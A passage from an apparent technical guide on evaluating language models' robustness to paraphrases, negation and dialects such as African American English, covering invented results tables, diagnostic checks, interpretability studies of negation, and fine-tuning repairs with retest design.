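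NIST published a draft of its own practices, AI 800-2, in January 2026, with a section on analysing and reporting results, and appears not to have released a final version yet. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organisations asked NIST to recommend stricter standards for AI systems in areas such as housing, lending and employment, including performance results for each protected class. The classes they name include race and national origin but not dialect. A dialect slice would be only indirect evidence about such groups, since not every member speaks the dialect and some speakers belong to other groups.

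### A model results table

This table shows how an evaluator could report one model's results. The numbers are invented, and the paraphrase row is the worked example. The evaluator chose paraphrases, negation and African American English (AAE) as primary tests in advance and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to those three. Each original question has one changed version, and people checked a sample of the marks.

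| Slice | Pairs | Original accuracy | Changed accuracy | Lost | Gained | Gap in points (95% interval) | p | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals, run again | 1,000 | 70.0% | 69.8% | 24 | 22 | 0.2 (−1.1 to 1.5) | 0.77 | Background variation |
| Paraphrases | 1,000 | 70.0% | 67.0% | 70 | 40 | 3.0 (1.0 to 5.0) | 0.004 | Lower accuracy |
| Negated questions | 400 | 80.0% | 62.0% | 96 | 24 | 18.0 (12.9 to 23.1) | < 0.001 | Lower accuracy |
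| AAE, written by speakers | 300 | 72.0% | 68.0% | 27 | 15 | 4.0 (−0.2 to 8.2) | 0.06 | Inconclusive |
| AAE with double negatives | 40 | 75.0% | 60.0% | 9 | 3 | 15.0 (−3 to 31) | 0.15 | Exploratory |

The last row uses the small-sample interval and the exact test. Notes under the table should give the model version, the provider, the reasoning and decoding settings, and the marking method. If the evaluator tried several wordings of each question, the notes should also give strict accuracy and the number of wordings.

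The gap for AAE is larger than the gap for paraphrases, but the evidence for it is weaker because there are fewer pairs. The AAE result is inconclusive because the interval includes both no gap and a gap of 8 points. With 14% of the pairs flipping, the evaluator would need about 680 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 4 points.

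## Working out what a failing slice reveals

A statistically significant gap can have several possible causes. In the previous section's invented results table, a model lost 96 correct answers when the evaluator negated the questions. The model may have ignored the "not", the answer key may have been wrong for some of the negated questions, or the model may tend to say "no" whatever the question. Evaluators need checks that separate these explanations.

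| Explanation | What went wrong | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty items | The changed question is unclear, or its answer key is wrong | People answer the changed questions without seeing the key |
| Harder task | The question is sound but takes more work for anyone | People answer both versions, and the evaluator compares their drop with the model's |
| Missing knowledge | The model lacks the fact or skill | The unchanged twin, meaning the original question in the pair |
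| Unused knowledge | The model has the knowledge but does not apply it under this wording | Other wordings, and step-by-step reasoning |
| Misread grammar | The model takes the sentence to mean something else | Translation into Standard English, then a finer slice |
| Output bias | The model favours certain answers whatever the question | A count of each answer, on questions balanced between the possible correct answers |

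### Using the checks

The first step is to collect human answers, because the other checks are of little use on a faulty question. If most people disagree with the answer key, the question is probably faulty. If most agree with it but people make more errors than on the original questions, the task has become harder. The people answering must know the kind of language being tested. Pan and colleagues warn that human readers may also misinterpret a dialect, so a panel of non-speakers could make sound questions look faulty.

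The twin question then shows whether the model has the knowledge. If it fails the original on repeated runs, its failure on the changed version reveals little about the change. If it succeeds, it may still have guessed, so the evaluator should try a few paraphrases too. (Any-wording accuracy gives an upper estimate of what the model knows.)

Asking a model to reason step by step helps to identify knowledge it has but did not use. GPT-4o, for example, recovered on dialect planning questions when asked to reason. But writing out the steps may also help a model read the sentence more accurately, so this check does not rule out that it first misread the grammar.

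Translation can separate the two. Take the earlier question about a worker's shift, which includes the sentence "He don't take no breaks." If a model answers seven hours instead of eight, the evaluator can ask it to put the sentence into Standard English:

- If it writes "He takes breaks", it has misread the grammar.
- If it writes "He does not take any breaks" and still answers seven, it can read the sentence but did not use that reading in its answer.

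A person should also translate the whole question. If the model answers the human translation correctly, the original wording was the obstacle. The translator should keep any ambiguity from the dialect version, because removing it would hide a faulty item.

To check for output bias, the evaluator counts how often the model gives each answer. A model that answers "no" to 90% of questions when half of the correct answers are "yes" is biased towards "no". When answers are free-form, the evaluator can look for recurring names or words, like the answers that models gave repeatedly to negated questions.

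An evaluator who applies any of these checks only to failed questions will see an improvement even if the check does nothing, because some unstable answers will be correct by chance. Suppose the model's answers to 24 of the 96 lost questions are unstable, and each has a 50% chance of being correct on any run. About 12 will be correct next time without any change. If step-by-step reasoning recovers 40 answers, only about 28 of those are due to the reasoning. The evaluator should therefore rerun the failed questions unchanged, and also apply the check to questions the model got right, since the check may make some of those answers wrong.

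### Three grammar rules under the microscope

If grammar may be causing the failures, the evaluator can divide a dialect slice into one slice per grammatical feature. Pan and colleagues did this with the Multi-VALUE software. They applied one rule at a time to three benchmarks, wherever a sentence allowed it, and compared the results with the Standard English originals.

The effects varied widely. Dropping "the" rarely lowered accuracy, while moving a phrase such as "in the blood" to the front of the sentence lowered it for all three models. The researchers then looked more closely at three rules that cause large drops and that the software always applies in more than one dialect:

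| Rule | Example of a changed question | Questions it applies to | Average drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" becomes "it" (existential "it") | "is it a difference between maid of honour and chief bridesmaid" | 1,629 | 3.1 |
| "You" becomes "y'all" | "can y'all drive with a beer in texas" | 1,377 | 1.3 |
| "Is" or "are" disappears before a noun phrase (zero copula) | "Alpha emission a type of what?" | 5,911 | 1.0 |

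GPT-4o mini answered all three of these examples correctly in Standard English and incorrectly after the change. For instance, it said there was no difference between a maid of honour and a chief bridesmaid, but answered "yes" to the version with "it".

For each rule, the researchers took the questions it applied to and kept those the model had answered correctly in Standard English. They compared the loss from that rule alone with the loss from all of the dialect's rules together. Each rule produced at least 45% of the full loss, and 64% to 85% in African American, Appalachian and Southern English.

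These percentages do not add up in the way one might expect. For Singaporean English, the study also tested three rules both separately and together. One leaves out prepositions, one is the zero copula, and one uses "one" to introduce a relative clause. The drops, in percentage points, were:

| Rules applied | All questions | Questions correct in Standard English |
|---|---|---|
| No prepositions | 0.49 | 2.79 |
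| Zero copula | 0.34 | 2.95 |
| "One" in relative clauses | 0.38 | 2.51 |
| Sum of the three | 1.21 | 8.25 |
| All three together | 2.00 | 5.77 |

In the right-hand column, each rule alone accounts for 44% to 51% of the combined loss, for a total of 143%. This is probably because a model has some unstable answers that almost any edit will change, so the same changes are counted under each rule. Over all questions, where gains offset losses, each rule accounts for only 17% to 25%. The 45% and 64–85% figures also come from originally correct answers, so they probably overstate each rule's effect. An equally small edit that stays within Standard English would be a useful control.

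The three rules in the main analysis also apply to a limited share of questions. Of the benchmarks' 32,667 usable questions, existential "it" can change about 5%, "y'all" 4% and the zero copula 18%. Multiplying each share by the rule's average drop and adding the results gives about 0.4 points. AAE as a whole lowered the models' scores by about 1.4 points on average over the same benchmarks. On this rough estimate, which ignores interactions between rules, the three rules account for about a quarter of the net drop in AAE. According to the study's summary, they can explain most of the degradation in several dialects, but the evidence for this covers only questions where a rule applies.

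The finer slice can also reveal faulty items. "Y'all" is normally plural, but the "you" in "can you drive with a beer in texas" means anyone. People who use "y'all" would need to say whether they would ever use it there. Another of the study's examples for this rule changes "You need to" to "Y'all gotta", which also changes the verb, so the test may not have isolated the pronoun completely.

Misread grammar is a more plausible cause of failures on existential "it", because a reader of Standard English may take "it" to refer to something mentioned earlier. An evaluator could test this by asking the model to restate the question and checking whether the restatement uses "there is".

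### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A different way to investigate a gap is to give the model a little practice and see whether the gap closes. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, compare this to exposing a patient to a small amount of a pathogen. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller set of examples. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the changed questions into a small training set and a test set.
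2. Measure the model's accuracy on the original test and on the changed test.
3. Fine-tune the model on the small training set. Stop when its accuracy on a separate set of original questions no longer improves.
4. Measure both accuracies again.

| Outcome | Changed questions | Original questions | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accuracy rises close to the original level | No change | The original training data lacked such examples |
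| 2 | No change | No change | This kind of model has a more basic weakness |
| 3 | Accuracy may or may not rise | Accuracy falls | The two sets conflict, for example because one contains a giveaway pattern |

The researchers tried it mainly on natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They used two small models that predate today's large language models, ESIM and a "decomposable attention" model.

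The negation test produced outcome 1. ESIM closed over 90% of the gap with only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of its original training set. So few examples can hardly teach a model a new ability. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model failed the test because of a blind spot in its training data.

But this test is weak evidence of whether ESIM could process negation. It only added the words "and false is not true" to the end of sentences, as in "The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true." The addition does not affect the correct answer, but it caused errors because the models had learned to associate words such as "not" with contradiction. A model only had to learn to ignore the extra phrase to close the gap. The same result on questions where "not" reverses the answer would be much more informative.

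Spelling errors gave outcome 2. Neither model improved much, and a version of ESIM that could read individual letters did no better. A test of arithmetic gave outcome 3. ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples, but its accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. It had probably not learned arithmetic, because three simple rules about wording were enough to score over 80%. For example, the second sentence contained "more than" or "less than" in 35% of the examples, and the correct label for 95% of these was "neutral".

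A reading comprehension test also gave outcome 3. Each passage ended with an added misleading sentence, so a model could improve by ignoring the last sentence. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) discusses the concern that fine-tuned models may learn patterns peculiar to the new examples, and notes that most earlier analysis covered inference rather than question answering.

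Outcome 3 also appears in later work. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) fine-tuned a RoBERTa model on 100 to 300 changed examples from a table-reasoning task. The model improved on difficult changed examples but got worse on the original tests.

Liu and colleagues warn that the method is uninformative when nearly all the new examples have the same answer, because the model can learn to give that answer every time. Similarly, if a set contains only negated questions and the correct answer is always the option the model would otherwise reject, the model can learn to reverse every answer, including those to ordinary questions. An evaluator should therefore include questions where a "not" leaves the answer unchanged.

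### Activation patching

Inoculation is done without looking inside the model. With open models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect, researchers can also look for where the model's processing of a negated question goes wrong.

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. In each layer, every word or part of a word has its own list of numbers, called a hidden state. Attention heads move information from one word's position to another, and neurons transform the information at a single position. The model predicts the next word from the hidden state at the last position in the prompt.

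Activation patching tests which of these components matter:

1. Run the model on "What is the capital of Spain?" and save its internal numbers. It answers "Madrid".
2. Run it on "What is not the capital of Spain?" It answers "Paris".
3. Run the negated question again, but replace the numbers in one component with those saved from the first run.
4. Measure how far the model's preference moves from "Paris" back towards "Madrid". A shift of 0% means no change, and 100% means that the preference is the same as for the original question.

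If the preference changes, that component carried part of the effect of "not". This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researcher changed the component and observed the result.

Yoon and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 3 12B, using 1,540 pairs in which the model had handled the negation successfully. Information about the negation mostly travelled in two stages. It went first from "not" to the words that state the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", where patching produced a shift of 15.1%, and then from those words to the last position in later layers, with a shift of 21.9%. The direct route from "not" to the last position mattered little, with a shift of 1.3%.

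### Suppressing one answer and promoting another

At the last position, "not" changed the hidden state in a similar direction whatever the question was about. The researchers averaged this change over many questions and called the average the negation signal. When they subtracted it from the hidden state, Gemma 3 12B went back to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. A single direction accounts for much of the effect of "not" in this model.

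That figure comes from the most effective layer in one model. In a separate comparison of four models, the researchers fixed the layer in advance. The table shows how often each model gave its original answer to the negated question, in per cent:

| Model | Signal left in place | Signal removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.6 | 41.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 13.8 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.1 | 11.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6 | 19.7 |

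The layer used for Llama was a poor choice. In a follow-up on factual questions, removing the signal from an earlier layer moved Llama's preference 21% of the way back. Even so, the evidence for a single strong signal is much better for Gemma than for Qwen or Llama.

The signal has three effects on later components in Gemma 3 12B:

- Some attention heads pay less attention to "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid".
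- Others pay more attention to "the capital of", which supports cities in general.
- Certain neurons promote a particular city, such as "Paris".

The researchers tested this by giving five attention heads and 256 neurons the values they had without negation. The model's preference moved 35.2% of the way back to the original answer, compared with 2.2% for randomly chosen components. The selected components matter, but most of the effect must also depend on others.

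The neurons tend to promote the same answer regardless of the original answer, which explains why models do worse when the answer to avoid is one they favour. Yoon and colleagues, who did not test people, contrast this with accounts of human negation in which people use the original answer to work out what to exclude.

### Why the suppression sometimes fails

Yoon and colleagues also compared successes with failures, in which the model repeated its original answer. In successes, for example, one attention head's attention to words such as "Spain" fell from 36.3% without negation to 8.6% with it. In failures, it fell from 38.1% to 17.2%. The head responded to the "not" in both cases, but less strongly when the model failed.

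They then strengthened the response in 606 failures by removing what five heads contributed from the answer-related words and doubling the change in the 256 neurons. This reduced the share of cases in which the model repeated its original answer from 100% to 57.6%. Making the same changes to randomly chosen components had very little effect, so a weak response does cause some of the failures.

The researchers suggest that the response is too weak to overcome strong support for the original answer. This would fit their finding that models repeat confident answers more often. But the support they measured passing through the selected heads was no stronger in failures than in successes in any of the four models. It is still unclear why the original answer is hard to suppress.

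### A shortcut in the later layers

*How Language Models Process Negation* gives a different explanation for the failures. It tests six open models of about 7 billion parameters, none yet trained to follow instructions, by having them complete sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ...".

On negated sentences, the models scored the right answer above the wrong one only 45% to 58% of the time, compared with 92% to 97% without negation. Yet the scores moved in the right direction in 95% to 98% of pairs. A model that was guessing would not respond so consistently, though its accuracy would also be near 50%.

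The researchers blame attention heads in the middle and later layers, which follow a shortcut of promoting words that often occur with the concept ("frog" with "amphibian") whether or not the sentence negates it. When the researchers switched off attention from a certain layer onwards, accuracy on negated sentences rose to between 64% and 69%. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 50.5% to 67.8%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best layer for each model after seeing the results. Accuracy also remained well below its level without negation, so the shortcut cannot be the only problem.

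Across checkpoints saved during OLMo 2's training, accuracy on negated sentences first dropped sharply, then rose again and levelled off. This suggests that the shortcut comes from the model learning which words go together before it learned to use "not" to override those associations.

The study also found evidence that models build a representation of the negated idea. Attention in the middle layers promoted "solid" for "not gas" and "America" for "not in Asia". The researchers used another language model to check the words that the middle layers promoted most. It found at least one word that fit the negated idea in over 80% of examples, and suppression of the original concept in over 30%. The researchers conclude that constructing the negated idea plays a larger part than suppressing the original one. However, many more words fit "not in Asia" than fit "in Asia", which may make construction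 easier to detect.

### Internal judgement and stated verdict

A model can also fail at the last step, when it turns its assessment into the answer the question asks for. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* by asking models whether a proposed answer was correct. They distinguish the model's judgement, which is its internal assessment, from its verdict, which is the answer it gives. If the question changes from "Is the proposed answer correct?" to "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", the judgement should stay the same and the verdict should reverse.

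To read the judgement, the researchers trained a simple formula, called a readout, to tell correct from incorrect answers using the model's final hidden state. The readout also picked up information about how the model had to reply. They therefore compared hidden states for the same answer under different instructions, found a small set of directions that changed with the instruction, and removed those directions from the readout. They call the result the isolated judgement.

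They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ones 1. These are averages over 14 combinations of model and benchmark:

| Instruction | Model's verdict | Isolated judgement |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" | 0.665 | 0.802 |
| "No" means correct | 0.617 | 0.781 |
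| "False" means correct | 0.593 | 0.787 |
| 0 means correct | 0.769 | 0.809 |

When the question was negated, the hidden state still contained better information about the answer than the model's verdict did. A general tendency to say "yes" cannot explain this, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halfway through the layers, the original readout worked about equally well with and without negation (0.783 and 0.786), and the disruption appeared in later layers.

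In the other rows, models had at least as much trouble when "No" or "False" meant that the answer was correct, although those questions contained no negation. Part of what looks like a failure to process "incorrect" may therefore be difficulty reversing the usual meaning of a reply. An evaluator can check for this by including reversed replies in a yes/no negation test.

Being able to read a judgement from the model's hidden state does not show that the model understood the question. Someone who overlooks the "not" in a question about whether a dolphin is a mammal still knows that it is one. Jang and colleagues found that the verdict got worse mainly where the model did not apply the reversal that the negation required. Their result shows that the model still had the knowledge, but not that it had worked out the right reply and then failed to give it. They describe their finding as a separation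 within the hidden state, not an account of the model's computation.

### Whether the three accounts agree

The three studies agree that the knowledge behind the original answer remains available inside the models, and that negation changes the calculation even in many cases where the final answer is wrong. The two studies of mechanism also agree that information about "not" first reaches the phrase it applies to or the words that state the kind of answer, and then moves to the end of the prompt.

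The two studies disagree about the main mechanism and the cause of failure. Yoon and colleagues describe suppression combined with a fixed preference for certain alternatives, and attribute failure to a response that is too weak. *How Language Models Process Negation* describes the construction of a negated idea, and attributes failure to a separate shortcut that overrides it.

The difference in mechanism may come from the questions. A model can represent "not a gas" as a solid or liquid, but "not the capital of Spain" has no such natural counterpart, so a model may have little to construct and default to a city it often names. The studies also used models at different stages of training. Nobody appears to have tested these explanations by running both sets of questions through the same models.

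The two causes of failure are compatible. A response can be too weak because something else, such as a shortcut, is pushing the model towards the original answer. Neither intervention removed most of the errors, which suggests that there are other causes.

### What "does not understand negation" can mean

The evidence supports a narrow claim that these models process negation unreliably and often give the answer that would be right without it. It contradicts the claim that "not" has no effect on a model. The models' correct answers and the effects of the interventions also count against the claim that they cannot process negation at all.

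Switching off attention heads can reveal a model's hidden ability, but a user cannot do this by rewording a question, so the model still fails the person asking. An evaluator should therefore report what the model did, such as how often it repeated its original answer, and use the internal evidence only to explain why.

These experiments also covered only open models with up to 32 billion parameters that gave short, direct answers. Closed models such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 also repeated many of their answers, but outside researchers cannot patch these models. Their failures may have the same causes, but so far the only evidence is that their answers look similar.

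## Repairing a weakness and testing the repair

Once evaluators know why a model fails on a slice, its developers can try to repair the weakness with more training or different instructions. A higher score on that slice is not enough to show that the repair worked, because the model may have learned a pattern specific to the test.

Take a model like the one in the earlier results table, with 80% on ordinary questions and 62% on negated ones. Suppose its developers fine-tune it on 1,000 questions into which software has inserted "not". These are invented scores:

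| Test questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New questions that the same software negated | 62% | 78% |
| New questions that people wrote in negated form | 64% | 69% |
| Questions with other cues, such as "without" or "un-" | 60% | 61% |
| Questions with a "not" that leaves the answer unchanged | 76% | 58% |
| Ordinary questions | 80% | 79% |

The rows after the first suggest that the model mostly learned to reverse its answer when it sees a "not" where the software usually puts one, although the first row alone suggests that the repair nearly closed the gap.

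### The retest

A retest should include four kinds of questions:

1. **New items.** These show whether the model has memorised the training questions. Paraphrases of a training question don't count as new.
2. **Items from a different construction method.** If software made the training examples, people should write these, or at least a different program should.
3. **Related slices left out of training.** Developers who train on "not" and "never" can hold back "without" and "un-". They should choose these slices before they see any results.
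4. **Unchanged questions.** These include the original versions and a few general benchmarks, and they reveal damage.

Evaluators need both accuracies as well as the gap, because the gap also shrinks when the model gets worse at ordinary questions. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on ordinary questions and stays at 62% on the weak slice, the gap shrinks from 18 points to 8.

A control model given the same amount of training on ordinary text is also useful for measuring how much of the improvement comes from training in general.

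### When the test and the training data share rules

*Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (Han, 2026) provides the clearest evidence for using a different construction method. Han's training data came from a collection of Korean dialect speech whose licence lets developers release models trained on it, but not the data. Han therefore tested whether synthetic dialect, which software makes by replacing words and endings in standard sentences, could take its place.

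Han trained copies of one model, Qwen3.8-27B, on either real or synthetic data and calculated how much of the benefit of real data the synthetic data recovered:

recovery = (score with synthetic data − score before training) / (score with real data − score before training)

One task was to identify which of five regions a sentence came from. The model scored 24.7% before training, 74.6% after training on 26,600 synthetic examples, and 79.4% after training on 8,600 real ones. The synthetic examples therefore produced 91.2% of the gain that the real ones did (49.9 of 54.7 points).

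Han used two kinds of measure for writing in dialect. The first, which checked for words on a list of known dialect forms, gave a recovery of 92.3% for the amount of dialect and 119.3% for matching the requested region, as if the imitation were better than the real data. The second, which counted the character sequences that the output shared with what dialect speakers had said, gave 72.4%.

The word list explains the difference. The conversion rules could produce every form on it for all five regions, so the model scored well by repeating the rules' vocabulary.

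Han then withheld 20% of the dialect forms from the rules and trained a new model on the resulting data. The first two rows of this table count only the withheld forms. Both models had 8,600 training examples:

| Recovery | Rules could produce the withheld forms | Rules could not |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of dialect (word list) | 91.8% | 8.1% |
| Match with the region (word list) | 101.9% | 25.6% |
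| Translating dialect into standard Korean | 64.2% | 67.6% |
| Identifying the region | 71.3% | 73.3% |
| Writing, compared with speakers' sentences | 67.9% | 70.2% |

The word-list measures fell by 84 and 76 points, while the other three rose slightly.

In another test, Han kept the same model and the same output and changed only the word list. Recovery was 84.8% when the rules could produce every form on the list, 32.8% when they could produce half of them, and −54.8% when they could produce none. The last figure is very uncertain because even the model with real training data used few of those forms. Han calls the share of scored forms that the rules can produce "metric-construction coverage". Evaluators who have both lists can calculate it before they train anything.

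The 8.1% means that the 91.8% mostly measured whether the rules had supplied the right words. It does not mean that the synthetic data was nearly useless, since a model can hardly guess dialect words it has never seen. The main comparison rests on one training run per model, the two training sets shared only about two-thirds of their source sentences, and no people judged the output. Still, a drop of around 80 points is far larger than the differences Han saw between repeated runs.

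The same problem can affect tests of accuracy. A model trained on Multi-VALUE questions may learn the software's rules, including its mistakes, and then do well on other Multi-VALUE questions. Questions that speakers of the dialect wrote, such as those in ReDial, are a better test of this repair.

Han also found that the software running the models had not applied the new training and had given no warning. The "trained" model gave the same probabilities as the original to five decimal places. Evaluators should check for this before they conclude that a repair has failed.

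### Repairs for paraphrases

One repair for paraphrases needs no training. Faghih and colleagues had models write several paraphrases of a question and then answer it with all the versions in view. They tried this on part of SimpleQA. The table shows the percentage of each kind of answer, before and after:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2 → 12.3 | 39.5 → 68.2 | 51.3 → 19.4 |
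| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 → 41.8 | 50.0 → 50.2 | 10.6 → 8.0 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 → 18.4 | 25.5 → 18.9 | 53.6 → 62.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0 → 5.8 | 39.2 → 54.0 | 56.7 → 40.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 → 2.0 | 3.7 → 10.8 | 95.3 → 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 → 1.1 | 2.4 → 21.8 | 97.2 → 77.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7 → 4.0 | 48.3 → 76.3 | 49.0 → 19.7 |

Six of the seven models gave more correct answers, but for five of those six, wrong answers rose by more because the models attempted more questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct answers rose by 3.1 points and its wrong answers by 28.7 points. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 18.9% to 15.3%.

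Whether this counts as a repair depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o improved, and GPT-4o improved more, even though its accuracy fell.

Faghih and colleagues suggest that the paraphrases help a model reach knowledge it already has. But more guessing could produce much the same result for most of these models. A simple control would be to tell the model to attempt every question, without writing paraphrases. If correct answers rise just as much, the paraphrases made no difference.

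*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) used fine-tuning instead. The training instructions tell the model to restate the question, write a paraphrase of it, and check that it would choose the same option for both.

Choi took multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each write one paraphrase of every question. Llama 3.1 8B then answered each of the three wordings with the options in eight different orders. For the new benchmark, Choi kept about 10,300 questions that Llama had answered inconsistently, getting all eight orders right in one or two of the wordings but not in all three.

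To measure consistency, Choi calculated a model's accuracy on each wording of a question, took the standard deviation of the three figures, and averaged it over all questions. The published score is the negative base-2 logarithm of that average, so it rises by 1 when the average halves. This table converts the scores back into percentage points, where a smaller spread means more consistent answers:

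| Model and subject | Accuracy | Average spread in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 78.1% → 79.8% | 22.0 → 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 73.8% → 68.5% | 26.4 → 20.1 |
| Mistral 7B, general knowledge | 69.7% → 73.5% | 15.8 → 13.8 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 34.4% → 40.5% | 15.1 → 16.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, general knowledge | 80.2% → 82.1% | 13.9 → 13.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, mathematics | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.5 → 3.5 |

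The spread fell in five of the six cases. Llama improved the most, but its accuracy in mathematics dropped by 5.3 points. Its improvement also comes partly from how Choi chose the questions. Some of Llama's answers were inconsistent by chance, so almost any change to the model would make it look more consistent on these questions. The results for Mistral and Qwen avoid this problem, and their gains are smaller.

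A small spread does not mean a model is right. Before training, Mistral had a smaller spread in mathematics than Llama, although it answered fewer than half as many questions correctly. The test questions also came from the same benchmark as the training questions, and the same two models wrote the paraphrases for both. A full retest would use paraphrases by people or a different model, and let the model being tested answer in its own words.

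### Repairs for negation

Yoon and colleagues designed a training method around their finding that a model's response to "not" is often too weak to displace a confident answer. The method works with logits, the raw scores a model gives each possible next piece of text before converting them into probabilities.

Suppose a model gives "Madrid" a score of 10 and "Paris" a score of 6 for "What is the capital of Spain?" With "not" in the question, the scores become 8 and 7. The "not" has moved both scores in the right direction, but "Madrid" still wins. The method enlarges this movement:

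target score = original score + β × (negated score − original score)

With β = 2, the targets are 6 for "Madrid" and 8 for "Paris". The method uses the smallest β, starting from 1, that puts another answer ahead by a required margin. The margin is proportional to the model's original lead, so a more confident answer needs a larger correction. If the margin is half the original lead of 4, "Paris" has to lead by 2, as it does when β = 2. The model then trains to produce the target scores for the negated question, with a penalty if its answers to ordinary questions change.

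The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on PopQA questions only, then tested it on new PopQA questions and on their five other benchmarks. They compared the method with three existing ones. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model an alternative answer to imitate. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the original answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer one answer to another. The results, in per cent, were:

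| Method | Answer change rate, PopQA | Answer change rate, other five | Right kind of answer, other five | Variety of answers, other five | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.1 | 46.9 | 96.6 | 80.1 | 78.0 |
| Confidence-adaptive method | 96.6 | 85.0 | 97.6 | 76.3 | 77.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8 | 86.5 | 99.1 | 39.1 | 77.0 |
| Unlikelihood training | 100.0 | 89.4 | 57.7 | 84.5 | 78.0 |
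| DPO | 100.0 | 99.2 | 52.6 | 83.7 | 77.4 |

DPO had the best answer change rate, but nearly half of its new answers on the other benchmarks were the wrong kind of thing, such as something other than a city when the question asked for one. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to repeat a few stock answers. On PopQA, the most common answer made up about 92% of the responses in a typical category. This fails when the stock answer is the one to avoid, and in those cases supervised fine-tuning lowered the answer change rate from 34.2% to 18.8%.

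The confidence-adaptive method reportedly raised the rate to 40.2% in those cases and to 67.1% in all others. These figures are hard to reconcile with the overall rates of 96.6% and 85.0% in the table, because an overall rate should normally lie between the rates for its two parts. It is therefore unclear how much the method helps when the answer to avoid is a favourite.

The method left accuracy on the original questions about the same, and the average on four general benchmarks fell by only 0.4 points before rounding. The gains also carried over to subjects outside the training data, including questions about images. But all six benchmarks used the same software and the same four cues, and the answer change rate does not check whether the new answer is correct. Testing the model on questions with "without" or "un-", and on questions that people wrote in negated form, would show whether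 it has learned more than how to react to these four cues.

Tan and Blanco trained on many more cues. Their models read a sentence from Wikipedia and predict whether the next one contains a negation. After "The room was extremely hot and crowded", for example, the next sentence might say that everyone felt "uncomfortable". The researchers trained separate versions on affixal cues, single words and longer phrases, with about 558,000 examples for each. They also trained a control on the same amount of text without negation, using a more general task about which sentences follow each other. This table shows accuracy on CondaQA, the benchmark of passages that contain negation, in per cent:

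| Model | No extra training | Control | Single words | Affixal cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 46.8 | 46.0 | 48.3 | 50.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 54.1 | 63.9 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48.6 | 32.3 | 48.8 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.9 | 51.8 | 59.1 | 59.6 |

Affixal training gave the best result for every model. But for RoBERTa, the control produced 9.8 of the 13.9 points, so about 70% of the improvement did not require training on negation. Tan and Blanco conclude that general training lowers performance, which is true of the other three models but not of RoBERTa. For the larger Llama model, affixal training added only 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

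Affixal cues may also have an advantage partly because they are more varied, since there are far more of them than single-word cues. When the researchers used six cues of each kind and the same number of examples for each cue, training on affixal cues still did best, but its lead over training on longer phrases was only 0.1 points on CondaQA for the larger Llama model.

The effects carried over to other cues. Affixal training raised RoBERTa's accuracy on CondaQA questions with single-word negations from 57.2% to 70.7%, though general training probably accounts for much of this gain too. Results on the four other negation benchmarks were mixed. On ScoNe-NLI, a test of inference, the larger Llama model's score rose from 53.4% to 64.4%, while RoBERTa's fell from 64.4% to 61.7%. On NevIR, the smaller Llama model's score rose from 43.1% to 50.6%. Each NevIR question has two options, so this is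 a rise from below chance to about chance. All five benchmarks test negation, so they don't measure whether the training damaged other abilities.

### Repairs for dialects

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and have it translate a dialect question into Standard English before answering. In the ReDial tests, a similar step generally helped but did not bring AAE scores up to the original Standard English level. Translation also fails if the model misreads the dialect.

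Han's translation task gives an idea of how difficult this step can be. Only 2.2% of Qwen3.8-27B's translations into standard Korean matched the reference exactly before training, and 24.7% did after training on real data. An exact match is a harsh standard, because a good translation can use different words. To test translation as a repair, evaluators should compare the model's own translations with a speaker's. They should also have the model rephrase the Standard English questions, in case rephrasing helps with all questions, not just those in dialect.

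Another approach is continued pre-training, in which developers train a finished model on more ordinary text. Srivastava and Chiang (2026), in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, trained Llama 2 7B on German, Italian and Arabic web text, nearly all of it in the standard varieties. In some versions, they changed the text first:

| Training text | Average gain on dialects, in points |
|---|---|
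| Unchanged | 2.8 |
| Random letter changes, at most one per word | 4.3 |
| Changes that imitate sound differences between dialects | 2.7 |
| Random replacement of word pieces | 2.8 |
| Words split into different pieces | 2.2 |

The gains are averages over nine combinations of language and task. The tasks included recognising what a user wants and finding names. The tests used real dialect text, including South Tyrolean and Neapolitan. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the model's internal representations of standard text, then applied them to dialect text.

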